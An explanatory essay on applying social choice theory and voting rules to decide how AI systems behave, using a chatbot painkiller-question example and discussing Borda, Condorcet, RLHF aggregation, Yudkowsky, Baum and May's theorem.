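# Using voting to decide how AI systems should behave, and why the idea appealed

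## What a vote on AI behaviour consists of

Voting on AI behaviour means asking a group of people what an AI system should do, then applying a fixed rule that turns their conflicting answers into one decision for the system to follow. Researchers have proposed it for self-driving cars, kidney exchange programmes and, more recently, chatbots. The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of combining many people's preferences into one collective decision. The field took shape in eighteenth-century France, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to count ballots.

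Suppose a chatbot's users disagree about how it should answer one kind of medical question. Someone with a bad back writes that her painkillers have stopped working and asks how far she can exceed the dose on the packet. The chatbot could answer in full, with figures (A), answer with a caution and refer her to a pharmacist or doctor (B), or refuse (C).

Developers face this choice. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company used to train its models either to comply fully with a risky request or to refuse it. With GPT-5, it began to reward a middle course, the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules. Answers of type B are often missing when users need them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sampled 100 real health conversations from each of four countries in the Global South and rated 128 of the 400 as high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT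 answered beyond its competence without sending the user to a professional, or played down something urgent. Users also disagree about how careful a chatbot should be. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the values behind people's rankings of chatbot answers, lists caution against helpfulness as one of the trade-offs people weigh.

To settle the painkiller question by vote, the developer asks 100 users. They are the voters, and A, B and C are the alternatives. Each voter fills in a ballot, which here is a ranking from best to worst. (Other ballots ask for a single favourite, for a list of everything the voter finds acceptable, or for a score.) The preference profile is the full record of how every voter ranks the alternatives, and a voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns any such profile into a winner or a collective ranking. Say the ballots come back like this:

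| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A (full answer) | B (caution and referral) | C (refusal) |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | C | A |

Forty-five people want the chatbot to give full information about overdoses, but would accept a careful answer with a warning. Thirty-five think a chatbot should not discuss overdoses at all, but prefer the careful answer to the full one. The remaining twenty most want the careful answer, and their second choice is no answer.

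### One profile, three winners

Plurality, the rule most familiar from political elections, picks the alternative that the most voters rank first. Here that is A, with 45 first places against 35 for C and 20 for B. Plurality ignores every ranking below first place, so it doesn't matter that 55 of the 100 voters put A last.

Majority rule compares two alternatives at a time, and the one that more voters prefer wins. No alternative here has more than half of the first places, but majority rule can still decide each pair. B beats A by 55 to 45, because the 35 voters who want refusal and the 20 who want caution all rank B above A. C beats A by the same margin, and B beats C by 65 to 35. The plurality winner, A, therefore loses head to head against both rivals. Borda noticed in 1784 that plurality could produce this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats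 it as the most pervasive problem with the rule.

B, by contrast, is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. The Copeland rule chooses the alternative that wins the most of these contests. It therefore chooses B, which wins two, while C wins one and A wins none.

Borda's own proposal was to use the whole ranking. Under the Borda count, each ballot gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the highest total wins. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place nothing:

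- A: 45 × 2 = 90
- B: 45 × 1 + 35 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120
- C: 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 90

B wins again. The agreement with Copeland makes more sense given that the Borda score also comes from the head-to-head contests. Copeland counts the contests an alternative wins, while Borda adds up the votes it receives in all of them. B received 55 votes against A and 65 against C, so its Borda score is 120.

That difference can change who wins. Suppose instead that 55 voters rank A, B, C and the other 45 rank B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats both rivals head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yet B wins the Borda count by 145 points to 110, because nobody ranks it last. *Voting Rules* (Singh, 2026), the notes to a Harvard lecture by the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, gives an example with only three voters in which the Condorcet and Borda winners also differ. Borda's supporters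 think B's wide acceptability should count for something, while Condorcet's think a majority that prefers A to everything else should get A. People who work on voting still disagree about this.

In the original profile, even C can win under instant-runoff voting. This method, which Ireland and Australia use, repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and counts those ballots for their next choice. B is removed first, with 20 first places, and all 20 ballots pass to C, which then defeats A by 55 to 45.

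| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 45 | 20 | 35 | A |
| Copeland rule | Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Borda count | Points for alternatives ranked below | 90 | 120 | 90 | B |
| Instant runoff | Votes in the final round | 45 | out | 55 | C |

The same 100 ballots can therefore produce the full answer, the careful answer or the refusal, depending on the voting method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also gives an example with 23 voters in which the Borda count and instant runoff produce exactly opposite rankings. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences in machine learning, calls the choice of method a value judgement in itself. The table supports that view, and it also shows that someone who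 chooses the method after seeing the ballots can choose the outcome.

Always taking the Condorcet winner doesn't avoid the choice, because sometimes there isn't one. Suppose a third of the voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. (A voter in the last group would rather the chatbot refused, but wants it to speak plainly if it does answer.) Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every alternative loses to another.

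The 45/35/20 profile avoids a majority cycle for a reason that the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If the alternatives lie along a line, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from her favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The three answers lie along a line from saying everything to saying nothing, and all 100 voters rank them accordingly. The Condorcet winner is then the middle voter's favourite. When the voters are ordered by first choice, with 45 for A, then 20 for B, then 35 for C, the fiftieth and fifty-first both favour B. Real chatbot answers differ in tone, length and content at once, so they can't be relied on to lie along a single line.

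The list of alternatives matters too. Had the developer offered only the full answer and the refusal, as in the days of comply-or-refuse training, C would have won by 55 to 45. Adding B to the ballot hands the plurality victory to A, although not one voter has changed her mind about A and C. Ranked ballots don't make the problem go away: under the Borda count C beats A when they stand alone and ties with it at 90 once B joins them. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can rule out this sort of dependence and meet a few other modest conditions as well.)

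### What somebody has to decide before the count

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides a designer's decisions into three kinds. Standing concerns whose views the process includes, measurement concerns how it identifies those views, and aggregation concerns how it combines them. The voting rules described above are all methods of aggregation. Baum argues that the designer cannot leave these decisions to the vote, since a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters. In the United States, he notes, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. He therefore doubts that voting spares designers any ethical choices, since society has no single aggregate view for them to find.

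Deciding who has standing can change the result more than choosing the voting rule. Suppose the 20 people who ranked B first are the nurses and doctors among the users, and the developer decides that professionals should have no vote on a service for the general public. A now has 45 of the remaining 80 ballots, an outright majority, and wins under every rule in the table. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They have standing and may well teach it to go fast, while the other people who breathe its exhaust have none. He also points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. A vote that excludes them leaves out the people who will live with the technology longest.

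The result of a vote depends on how preferences are measured, because people do not have one fixed ranking for a survey to record. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, but one that relies on her answers to a questionnaire will save fuel. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a small child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot gave the treatment in clinical guidelines. The other gave what local patients have come to expect, such as antibiotics for the cold, which do nothing for it. Most participants preferred the second chatbot. The researchers then showed another 100 people the same treatments, but added a sentence of explanation before the guideline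 treatment (for the cold, that antibiotics are for bacterial infections). Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice, both among people with less schooling and among those with more. This was a convenience sample at one institution, so the size of the shift may not carry over elsewhere, but it is hard to say which of the two sets of votes recorded what people "really" wanted.

A ranking also leaves out how much each voter cares. The 45 who prefer the full answer may do so only mildly, while some of the 35 who want a refusal may feel strongly because they have lost a relative to an overdose. The ballots don't record this difference. Scores would capture some of it, but to combine them the designer would have to decide whether one person's eight out of ten means the same as another's.

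Baum's scheme does not separately address who writes the alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues do, and rightly, since adding B changed the plurality count. The problem is harder for a chatbot than for an election, because any message has practically endless possible answers and voters can rank only a handful.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows these decisions in practice. The company decided who had standing by recruiting about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. To measure their views, it showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and asked them to rank four possible answers to each. AI models had written the answers, so they also produced the options on the ballot. A follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues gives an example of aggregation. In that study, 982 people ranked three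 answers to each prompt they saw, and the researchers merged the rankings by averaging the position of each answer. This produces the same order as a Borda count when everybody ranks the same answers, though the researchers do not use that term. They acknowledge that other prompts, populations and ways of aggregating would have given other results.

### What the ballots are about

People who speak of "voting on AI behaviour" can mean votes on quite different things, and an argument for voting on one of them does not necessarily apply to the others.

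The simplest thing to vote on is a single decision, such as what a chatbot should do now with one user's question. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) is the best-known design of this kind. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) describes how it works: a voting rule combines individual preferences over the particular options in the dilemma. The same paper gives a self-driving car with failed brakes and priority-setting in kidney exchange as examples of where automated ethical decisions might be needed. There is no time to hold an election between the brakes failing and the crash, so a system that votes on single decisions needs some stand-in for the voters.

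People can also vote on a model's answers during training, usually without thinking of it as voting. In the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like that answer. The reward model then scores new answers that no annotator has read, and the developer uses these scores to train the AI model towards answers people are predicted to prefer.

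In the painkiller example, one annotator might compare A with B and another B with C, and perhaps nobody would compare A with C. Each annotator has filled in only part of a ballot. These partial ballots cover a small sample of questions, and the reward model has to extend them to all the others. If the annotators agree, this is ordinary statistical estimation. If they disagree, fitting one score to each answer aggregates their preferences, whether or not anybody meant to choose a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that conflicting preferences are combined implicitly or not at all throughout the development of AI systems, including in the choice of training data and objectives, and that the public seldom has a say even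 in whether a system should exist.

The third possible object of a vote is a written principle. People would vote on a sentence such as "When a wrong dose could kill, give general information and refer the user to a professional," instead of ranking answers about painkillers. Some developers already train models on documents made of such principles, which they call constitutions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) collected principles from members of the public and fine-tuned a language model on them. One vote on a principle can cover thousands of conversations that the voters never imagined. It also leaves more to interpretation, because a person or a model must work out what the principle requires in each conversation and what to do when it conflicts with another principle that voters approved.

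People can vote on one kind of thing and have their votes used to change another. OpenAI's 1,000 participants ranked answers, and the company used the rankings to revise its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this document as a mixture of background values and explicit rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings differed from the document, then drafted amendments. OpenAI reviewed the amendments internally, without putting them to the participants, and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

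## The lack of an agreed moral theory as a reason to vote

One common reason to put the painkiller question to a vote, rather than let the developer decide alone, is that no moral theory has enough support to settle it and the developer's opinion carries no special weight. Researchers were making versions of this argument long before chatbots became popular. An early and influential version came from someone who thought direct voting was a bad idea for the time being.

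### From extrapolated wishes to ballots

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. He thought they should not give it a short list of moral principles, however wise the principles looked, because the programmers might be wrong and a powerful machine would impose their error on everyone. People still remembered segregated buses when he wrote, and he wondered which of our habits would appal people later.

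Yudkowsky's alternative was a machine that works out what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. The machine predicts what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts where those predicted wishes agree.

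Yudkowsky opposed direct voting because a ballot records people's decisions rather than their volitions. He expected humanity to switch to direct voting once people's decisions had caught up with their volitions. He also did not equate agreement with majority rule, since a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. But he wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and later advocates of voting make much the same point. In a report with the same title as Yudkowsky's, Tarleton (2010) presented the scheme as a way to avoid programming in any specific normative theory.

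Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005) considered more ordinary machines, and discussed how to build artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Work in this field distinguishes top-down designs, in which programmers impose an ethical theory, from bottom-up ones, in which a system can learn its standards, much as children do. Bottom-up designers still have to choose whom the system learns from, even though they needn't choose a theory. *Artificial morality* described machines that emulate "morally praiseworthy" human behaviour, which requires somebody to decide first which behaviour deserves praise. Baum later pointed out that coherent extrapolated volition and at least some bottom-up designs are forms of social choice, since both combine many people's values into one set, though hardly anyone working on either had discussed how to combine them.

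Research on fairness also lacked an agreed moral theory. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that software for sorting people, such as applicants to a university, should treat similar people similarly. That requires a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose at hand, which they described as hypothetical. Whether two students with the same marks are similar if one went to a much worse school is a moral question, and someone has to answer it before the method can be applied. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, quote Dwork's group as conceding that, without ground-truth ethical principles, one must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". Noothigattu's group then asks how society could agree even on an approximation when ethicists cannot.

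Their answer was to vote, and two earlier position papers had pointed that way. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered groups of people and machines that make decisions together. They asked whether one could treat ethical principles as the preferences of an extra, "dummy" member of the group. But they warned that combining preferences alone may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle, so they wanted principles to constrain the result.

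Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) argued in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that a moral AI can succeed without dictating one true answer to questions that divide people, such as whether lying to protect a relative is wrong or a duty. They suggested that a designer could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values that everybody shares, or build models of many people's moral values and combine their judgments by voting. Noothigattu's team took up the last suggestion and built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to a website about crash dilemmas. They concluded that designers can automate ethical decisions, even without ground-truth principles, by aggregating people's opinions.

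### The argument in full

Put together, these proposals suggest an argument along the following lines.

1. The machine has to act, and its actions matter morally.
2. Ethicists do not agree on a theory that would tell it what to do.
3. Its designers have no authority to impose their own moral view on everyone else.
4. A vote uses everyone's view and produces a decision.
5. So the machine should do what a vote decides.

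The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because other procedures could also produce a decision. Drawing one ballot at random and obeying it would, in a sense, also use everyone's view. Each user could decide for herself, or a regulator could decide for all users. Anyone defending step 5 has to show that voting is better than these alternatives, and what counts as better depends on why she favored voting in the first place.

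The argument is attractive for at least three reasons. First, designers avoid imposing their own morality on strangers. Second, voting has democratic legitimacy because people get a say in decisions that affect them. Third, a voting rule with a tie-break gives an answer in every case, including those nobody foresaw, so designers can start now and add moral principles later if philosophers or lawmakers supply them.

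These attractions can come apart. A designer who copied the moral views of one random stranger would show restraint, but would give nobody else a say. A national referendum gives everyone a say, but can't be held while a car is skidding. Tossing a coin settles every case and has neither of the other merits. (Baum adds a further reason, that a crowd may judge better than an individual. It needs separate treatment, because it assumes that there are right answers for the crowd to find.)

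### Whether the machine must act, and whether nobody agrees

Premise 1 is true of a car whose brakes have failed. Even then, Noothigattu's team would use the vote only if no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule might settle it. Many machines have more time to decide. A content filter can hold a post until a person has looked at it, and a chatbot can ask the woman with the bad back what she has already taken. Refusing to answer is also a choice, as option C showed, but asking for help may be better than any of the options put to a vote.

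If people's extrapolated wishes turned out too contradictory or too hard to predict, Yudkowsky wanted his machine to leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Premise 1 also assumes that the machine exists, but Bachmann and colleagues note that people may consider any use of AI in some settings harmful or unethical.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a description of moral philosophy. Greene and colleagues find a practical problem with each of the three main Western traditions. Rules of duty are easy to implement but may be rigid. Weighing consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong, and virtue is opaque and needs long training towards a standard nobody can state. They also observe that agreeing on a theory would not be enough. A rule like "don't lie" is not written in terms of a machine's movements, so the machine would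 still have to recognise which of its messages are lies. A vote on particular options has an advantage here because the voters make that judgement themselves.

But people who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases. Followers of Kant and of Mill would readily agree that a chatbot should not talk a stranger into an overdose, though they would give different reasons. Greene and colleagues note that much of common-sense morality can be written down as rules, as the law shows. Designers can settle these cases without an agreed theory or a vote. The lack of an agreed theory matters as a reason to vote in the remaining cases, such as whether a chatbot should tell an adult who asks how much of a drug would be an overdose.

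A further difficulty in those cases is that people disagree about voting too, as Borda and Condorcet did. If a designer may not program in a moral theory because ethicists disagree, then she should not program in a voting rule either, since voting theorists also disagree. Noothigattu's team offer a partial answer, which is that under their statistical model of the voters, the same option wins under all the common rules. But real ballots needn't fit such a model, as the painkiller poll showed. Advocates of voting therefore have to explain why imposing a disputed procedure is less serious than imposing a disputed morality.

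### How much the designers give up

Yudkowsky defends something like premise 3 with a thought experiment in which members of al-Qaeda are programming the first superintelligence and sincerely want not to ruin the future. Neither he nor they would want the other's morality built in, but each could advise the other to consult the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the advice he would give them.

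This is a good argument, and it works without an agreed moral theory as long as two parties each fear what the other would do. It is weaker when they have less to fear. A company that sells one of many competing chatbots isn't deciding the future of the species, and users who dislike its morality can go elsewhere. Newspapers and doctors already act on disputed moral views without putting them to a vote. Premise 3 looks more plausible the more powerful the system is and the harder it is to avoid.

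Baum raises a different objection. He accepts that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but denies that voting keeps designers' own ethics out of the machine. Designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and those decisions can outweigh everything else. He cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which values future gains above present ones, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Some of that spread came from differences in what people were asked to value, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement. A designer who asks people how much weight a car should give to future pollution could get almost any answer, depending on how she asks.

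Standing can matter just as much. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock. If they learn their values from humans alone, they may continue or worsen the cruelties of factory farming. If the animals' values count too, the robots might treat them better or, in the extreme case, set them free.

Designers sometimes make these choices without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Baum describes this as a "vote early and often" principle and thinks one vote per person might have worked better. His example gives designers a reason to choose a voting rule deliberately, even if doing so doesn't let them avoid ethical questions.

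Baum concludes that the argument from people's right to a say holds only in a weaker form. Yudkowsky had recognised the difficulty in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argued that such decisions differ in degree, and that choosing a method for working out what people want imposes less on them than handing them Ten Commandments, especially if they can use the method to replace the method itself.

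The difference in degree is real, but its size depends on the choice. A developer who commits to a voting rule before she sees the painkiller ballots gives up some control, because she doesn't know whether the rule will select the full answer, the cautious one or the refusal. But if she excludes nurses and doctors from the vote, she can make a fair guess at the result. Letting the voters admit others later doesn't entirely solve this problem, because she picked the voters who would decide. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans now alive and let the majority of their extrapolated volitions decide whether to include chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision.

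Even if the designer is scrupulous, anyone who wants to steer a machine that follows society's aggregate values has a reason to change society. In the starkest example in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), someone kills all the supporters of rival views, and a machine that counts only the living then follows the killer's views. Past genocide has similarly left Indigenous peoples' values underrepresented in any count of people now alive.

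A designer who wants to correct for this needs a standard for which changes in people's values are legitimate, such as those from education, and which are not. Baum argues that the designer can't derive this standard from society's aggregate values, because the standard affects what those values are. If he is right, every voting system needs at least one moral principle that isn't chosen by vote.

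### Popular, right and legitimate

Even if the designers have chosen the voters fairly and measured their views well, a majority can still be wrong, and its support for an action does not make that action right. Voters may lack information, as Fred did, and as many participants in Bangalore seem to have when they favoured antibiotics for a cold.

A ranking may also be a poor record of what people believe. Baum prefers the word "values" because "preferences" may be too narrow for everything people care about. In one of his examples, one person thinks serious pollution is categorically forbidden, and another thinks it is categorically forbidden to stop anyone driving as they like. A ballot records each of them as having a favourite option, so counting the votes trades off one prohibition against the other, even though each person believes theirs can't be traded off.

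Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, explain why a vote cannot simply replace moral reasoning. (This is Kevin Baum; the objections above are Seth Baum's.) They separate moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, from social aggregation, which combines different people's opinions about it. Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. They mark each consideration as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for each option:

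| Option | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
| Keep the picture | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable |

Removing the picture has one favourable mark and keeping it has two. If an option needs at least two favourable marks to be permissible, the system must keep the picture. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, the system may neither remove nor keep it. Combining moral considerations therefore raises the same difficulty as combining ballots, because the method used can decide the outcome.

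To avoid all this, a designer might ask people whether to remove the picture and follow the majority, but each of those people still has to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record in some way. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral weighing, often to a place where nobody can inspect it.

Suppose three moderators agree that the picture should stay only if it has real historical value and that value outweighs the harm to the child's dignity. Ann accepts both claims and votes to keep it. Ben accepts the historical value but thinks dignity matters more, so he votes to remove it. Carla thinks such value would outweigh the harm but doesn't see it in this picture, so she also votes to remove it. They remove the picture by two votes to one, even though two of the three think it has historical value and two think such value would outweigh the harm. Philosophers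 call this the discursive dilemma. A user who asked why the picture was removed could not get a reason that most of the moderators accept.

A defender of voting can grant all of this. A procedure can be legitimate, in the sense that people have good reason to accept its results, without always being correct. Someone who loses a referendum on speed limits may think the new limit is foolish and still believe she ought to keep to it. Baum and Slavkovik discuss proposals of this general kind by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) and by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025). The idea is that when people cannot agree on what matters morally, AI should be guided by principles produced by a fair public process, and nobody has to show that those principles are true.

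This seems the best reply to the objection that popular is not the same as right, but it also sets a much higher standard for the vote. People who take part in a referendum know that they are voting and what will follow. They have usually heard arguments on both sides, and they can campaign to reverse the result. Visitors to the crash-dilemma website were in a different position. The site was built to study how people make such decisions, and Noothigattu's team began its project when they realised that the same data could be used to automate those decisions. The 1.3 million visitors supplied evidence about public opinion, but it is much less clear that they authorised anything, or that someone who disagrees with them has a reason to accept the outcome.

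Legitimacy also limits what a vote may cover. Baum and Slavkovik borrow the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some matters are for individuals to decide. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block such pictures, and letting the views of millions of other users decide for her would violate her autonomy. For shared systems, they see a case for giving certain people a veto, such as a doctor in medical triage. Someone therefore has to decide which questions should be settled collectively before a vote is held.

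Bachmann and colleagues (2026) base their case on respect for human autonomy and on the fact that a small number of people now make design choices with effects across society. Their case would still hold if ethicists agreed on a moral theory, even though premise 2 would then be false and the original argument would fail. People could still object to a company that imposed the correct morality on them without asking.

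It also leads them to want collective input throughout development, even on properties affected by the choice of model architecture, with public deliberation or expert intermediaries to help people who don't know the technical details. They say that democratic government is more than adding up preferences. They suggest that the public should also decide how much weight each group has, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

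Somebody would have to appoint the council, so Seth Baum's objection applies to that appointment too. Democracies have the same problem, since nobody can elect the drafters of a first constitution under its own rules. This is tolerable because later generations can amend the constitution, and the builders of an AI system would have to offer a comparable way to make changes.

### The vote as a fallback

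*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* also makes the more modest proposal that its approach could serve as a foundation to which designers add ethical and legal principles as these become available. The car first tries to avoid the dilemma, then follows the law, and consults the vote only if neither settles the matter. On this view, the machine must do something, and nobody has to claim that the majority is right, only that its choice is less arbitrary than one programmer's opinion or a coin toss.

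That is persuasive for cases the rules don't cover, but Greene and colleagues also describe cases where a rule applies and produces an unacceptable result. Suppose the law forbids a car to cross a solid white line, a child has run into the road, and the opposite lane is empty. The rule forbids swerving into that lane, so if votes are held only when no rule applies, there would be no vote. Aristotle wanted a judge with the virtue of equity, who could correct the law in such cases as well as fill its gaps. A designer could let votes override the rules, but then a majority could also set aside rules that protect people from majorities. She would have to decide which rules a vote can override.

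A voting rule that always gives an answer can also hide how little support that answer has. With two options, majority rule returns the same winner at 51 to 49 as at 95 to 5. Yudkowsky at first proposed that his machine should need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. Two days later he had doubts, because the rule might make the programmers' initial design too hard to change. Designers of voting systems could borrow the idea and treat a narrow result as a reason to choose the cautious option or consult a person. Voting would then lose part of its appeal, because the machine would no longer reach its own decision in every case and somebody would have to set the margin.

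The fallback argument also conflicts with the appeal to legitimacy. If the vote is a stand-in for moral knowledge that we lack, a well-established principle should replace it as soon as we find one. But if people have a right to decide how the machine treats them, experts who find such a principle should still have to persuade the voters. Suppose a panel of ethicists agreed that chatbots should always give adults full information about their medicines, while most users still wanted the cautious answer. A developer who had defended her vote on both grounds would have to choose between them. She would also have to judge whether the ethicists agreed enough for their principle to count as established, which is the kind of judgement the vote was meant to spare her.

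## Equal treatment of voters as a reason to vote

People who disagree about whether a chatbot should give overdose figures may still agree on a fair way to decide. Two children can agree that one cuts the cake and the other chooses, even if they disagree about who deserves more. If designers could defend a voting rule as fair, they could answer the objection that voting theorists disagree just as ethicists do. They would list the conditions any fair procedure has to meet and show that only one rule meets them, without having to argue that the rule gives good results.

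Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, explains why results are a poor test of whether a procedure treats people as equals. A majority vote gives everyone what they want when they all agree, but only some people what they want when they disagree, so the same procedure can look equal or unequal. He therefore looks at how a procedure handles votes, using two conditions from social choice theory, anonymity and neutrality.

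### May's theorem

Suppose the developer offers only two answers to the painkiller question, the full answer (A) and the refusal (C), and each of the 100 users votes for one of them or abstains. Three conditions on the voting rule seem hard to object to:

- Anonymity: voters count equally. If two users exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike. If everyone who voted for A votes for C instead, and the other way round, the result switches too.
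- Positive responsiveness: votes help the option they are for. If some people move towards A and nobody moves away from it, A does no worse than before, and if the result was a tie, A now wins.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions and always gives a result, which may be a tie.

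May's conditions are mild, but they rule out surprisingly many voting rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rule assigns a result (A wins, C wins or a tie) to every possible set of votes. Three people who each vote for A or C can produce eight sets of votes, so a committee of three has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, of which only one meets May's conditions.

The proof is short. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of slides named after May's paper, deals with ties first and then with majorities. With 100 voters it goes like this:

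1. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter.
2. Suppose the vote is 50 to 50 and the rule picks A. If everybody now switches sides, C must win, by neutrality. But the count is still 50 to 50, so A must win, by anonymity. Both cannot be true, so a 50–50 vote has to be a tie.
3. Move one voter from C to A. The count is 51 to 49, and because the result was a tie before, A now wins by positive responsiveness. A keeps winning as more voters join it, so it wins with any majority.
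4. By neutrality, the same holds for C.

If 20 people abstain, the argument starts from 40 votes each. With 101 users it starts from 50 votes each and one abstention.

Hansen also shows that May's theorem needs every condition, by giving rules that each break only one. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for A, but not for C, breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everybody agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because one more vote for A may leave the tie in place.

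The disagreement between Borda and Condorcet also disappears when there are only two options. The economist Eric Maskin observes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) that plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all reduce to majority rule in this case. So a developer with two options seems to have a default that needs no moral theory. She doesn't need an opinion about overdoses, and anyone who prefers a different rule has to say whose vote should count for more or which option should be favored from the start.

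### What the conditions take for granted

A voting rule should sometimes favor one option. Many people think a jury should need more than a bare majority to convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A developer might likewise want two thirds of users to support giving overdose figures before the chatbot does so, since a wrong figure could kill someone and a refusal usually would not. Choosing the cautious option when the result is narrow has the same effect. Such rules violate neutrality, one of the conditions in May's theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that neutrality is appropriate when one mistake is so much worse than the other.

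Anonymity, the rule that a vote counts the same whoever casts it, is a moral position too, though a more popular one. It gives one vote to a woman with a bad back and one to a user who has never taken a painkiller. Some people think everyone should have an equal say in shared decisions, while others think those with more to lose should have more say. A designer who adopts anonymity sides with the first group. Because the rule ignores who the voters are once they are on the list, it matters more who is put on the list.

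These commitments are much smaller than a complete moral theory, and most people would accept them for a vote on where to hold the office party. The argument for a default is therefore strongest where the options are morally similar and the voters have similar stakes. The questions that make people want a theory of machine ethics tend not to meet these conditions.

### A mild majority against an intense minority

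Ranked ballots also appeal because nobody has to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work started modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Such comparisons are difficult even if they do have meaning. Maskin points out that if someone claims to prefer A to B, we can offer her both and watch which she picks, but we have no similar test of how much she prefers it. Offering her gambles would measure her attitude to risk instead. Even if we could measure satisfaction, we might not want to act on it, since a person who is content only with caviar would then have a claim to caviar.

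Suppose a company asks 100 users whether its chatbot should add calorie counts to recipes. Ninety find the numbers slightly useful. The other ten are recovering from eating disorders, and the numbers could set them back by months. The vote is 90 to 10, so under majority rule the company adds the calorie counts. If the benefit to each of the ninety is 1 unit and the harm to each of the ten is 20, the decision does 90 units of good and 200 of harm.

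The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two results that explain the problem. According to the Rae–Taylor theorem, majority rule gives every voter the best chance of getting her way, provided each is equally likely to favour either option. Majority rule also produces the most total satisfaction if everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the rule that does the most good overall weights each person's vote in proportion to her stake. In the recipe case, votes worth 1 and 20 would reverse the result but break anonymity. The company therefore has to choose between giving people an equal say and giving their interests equal weight.

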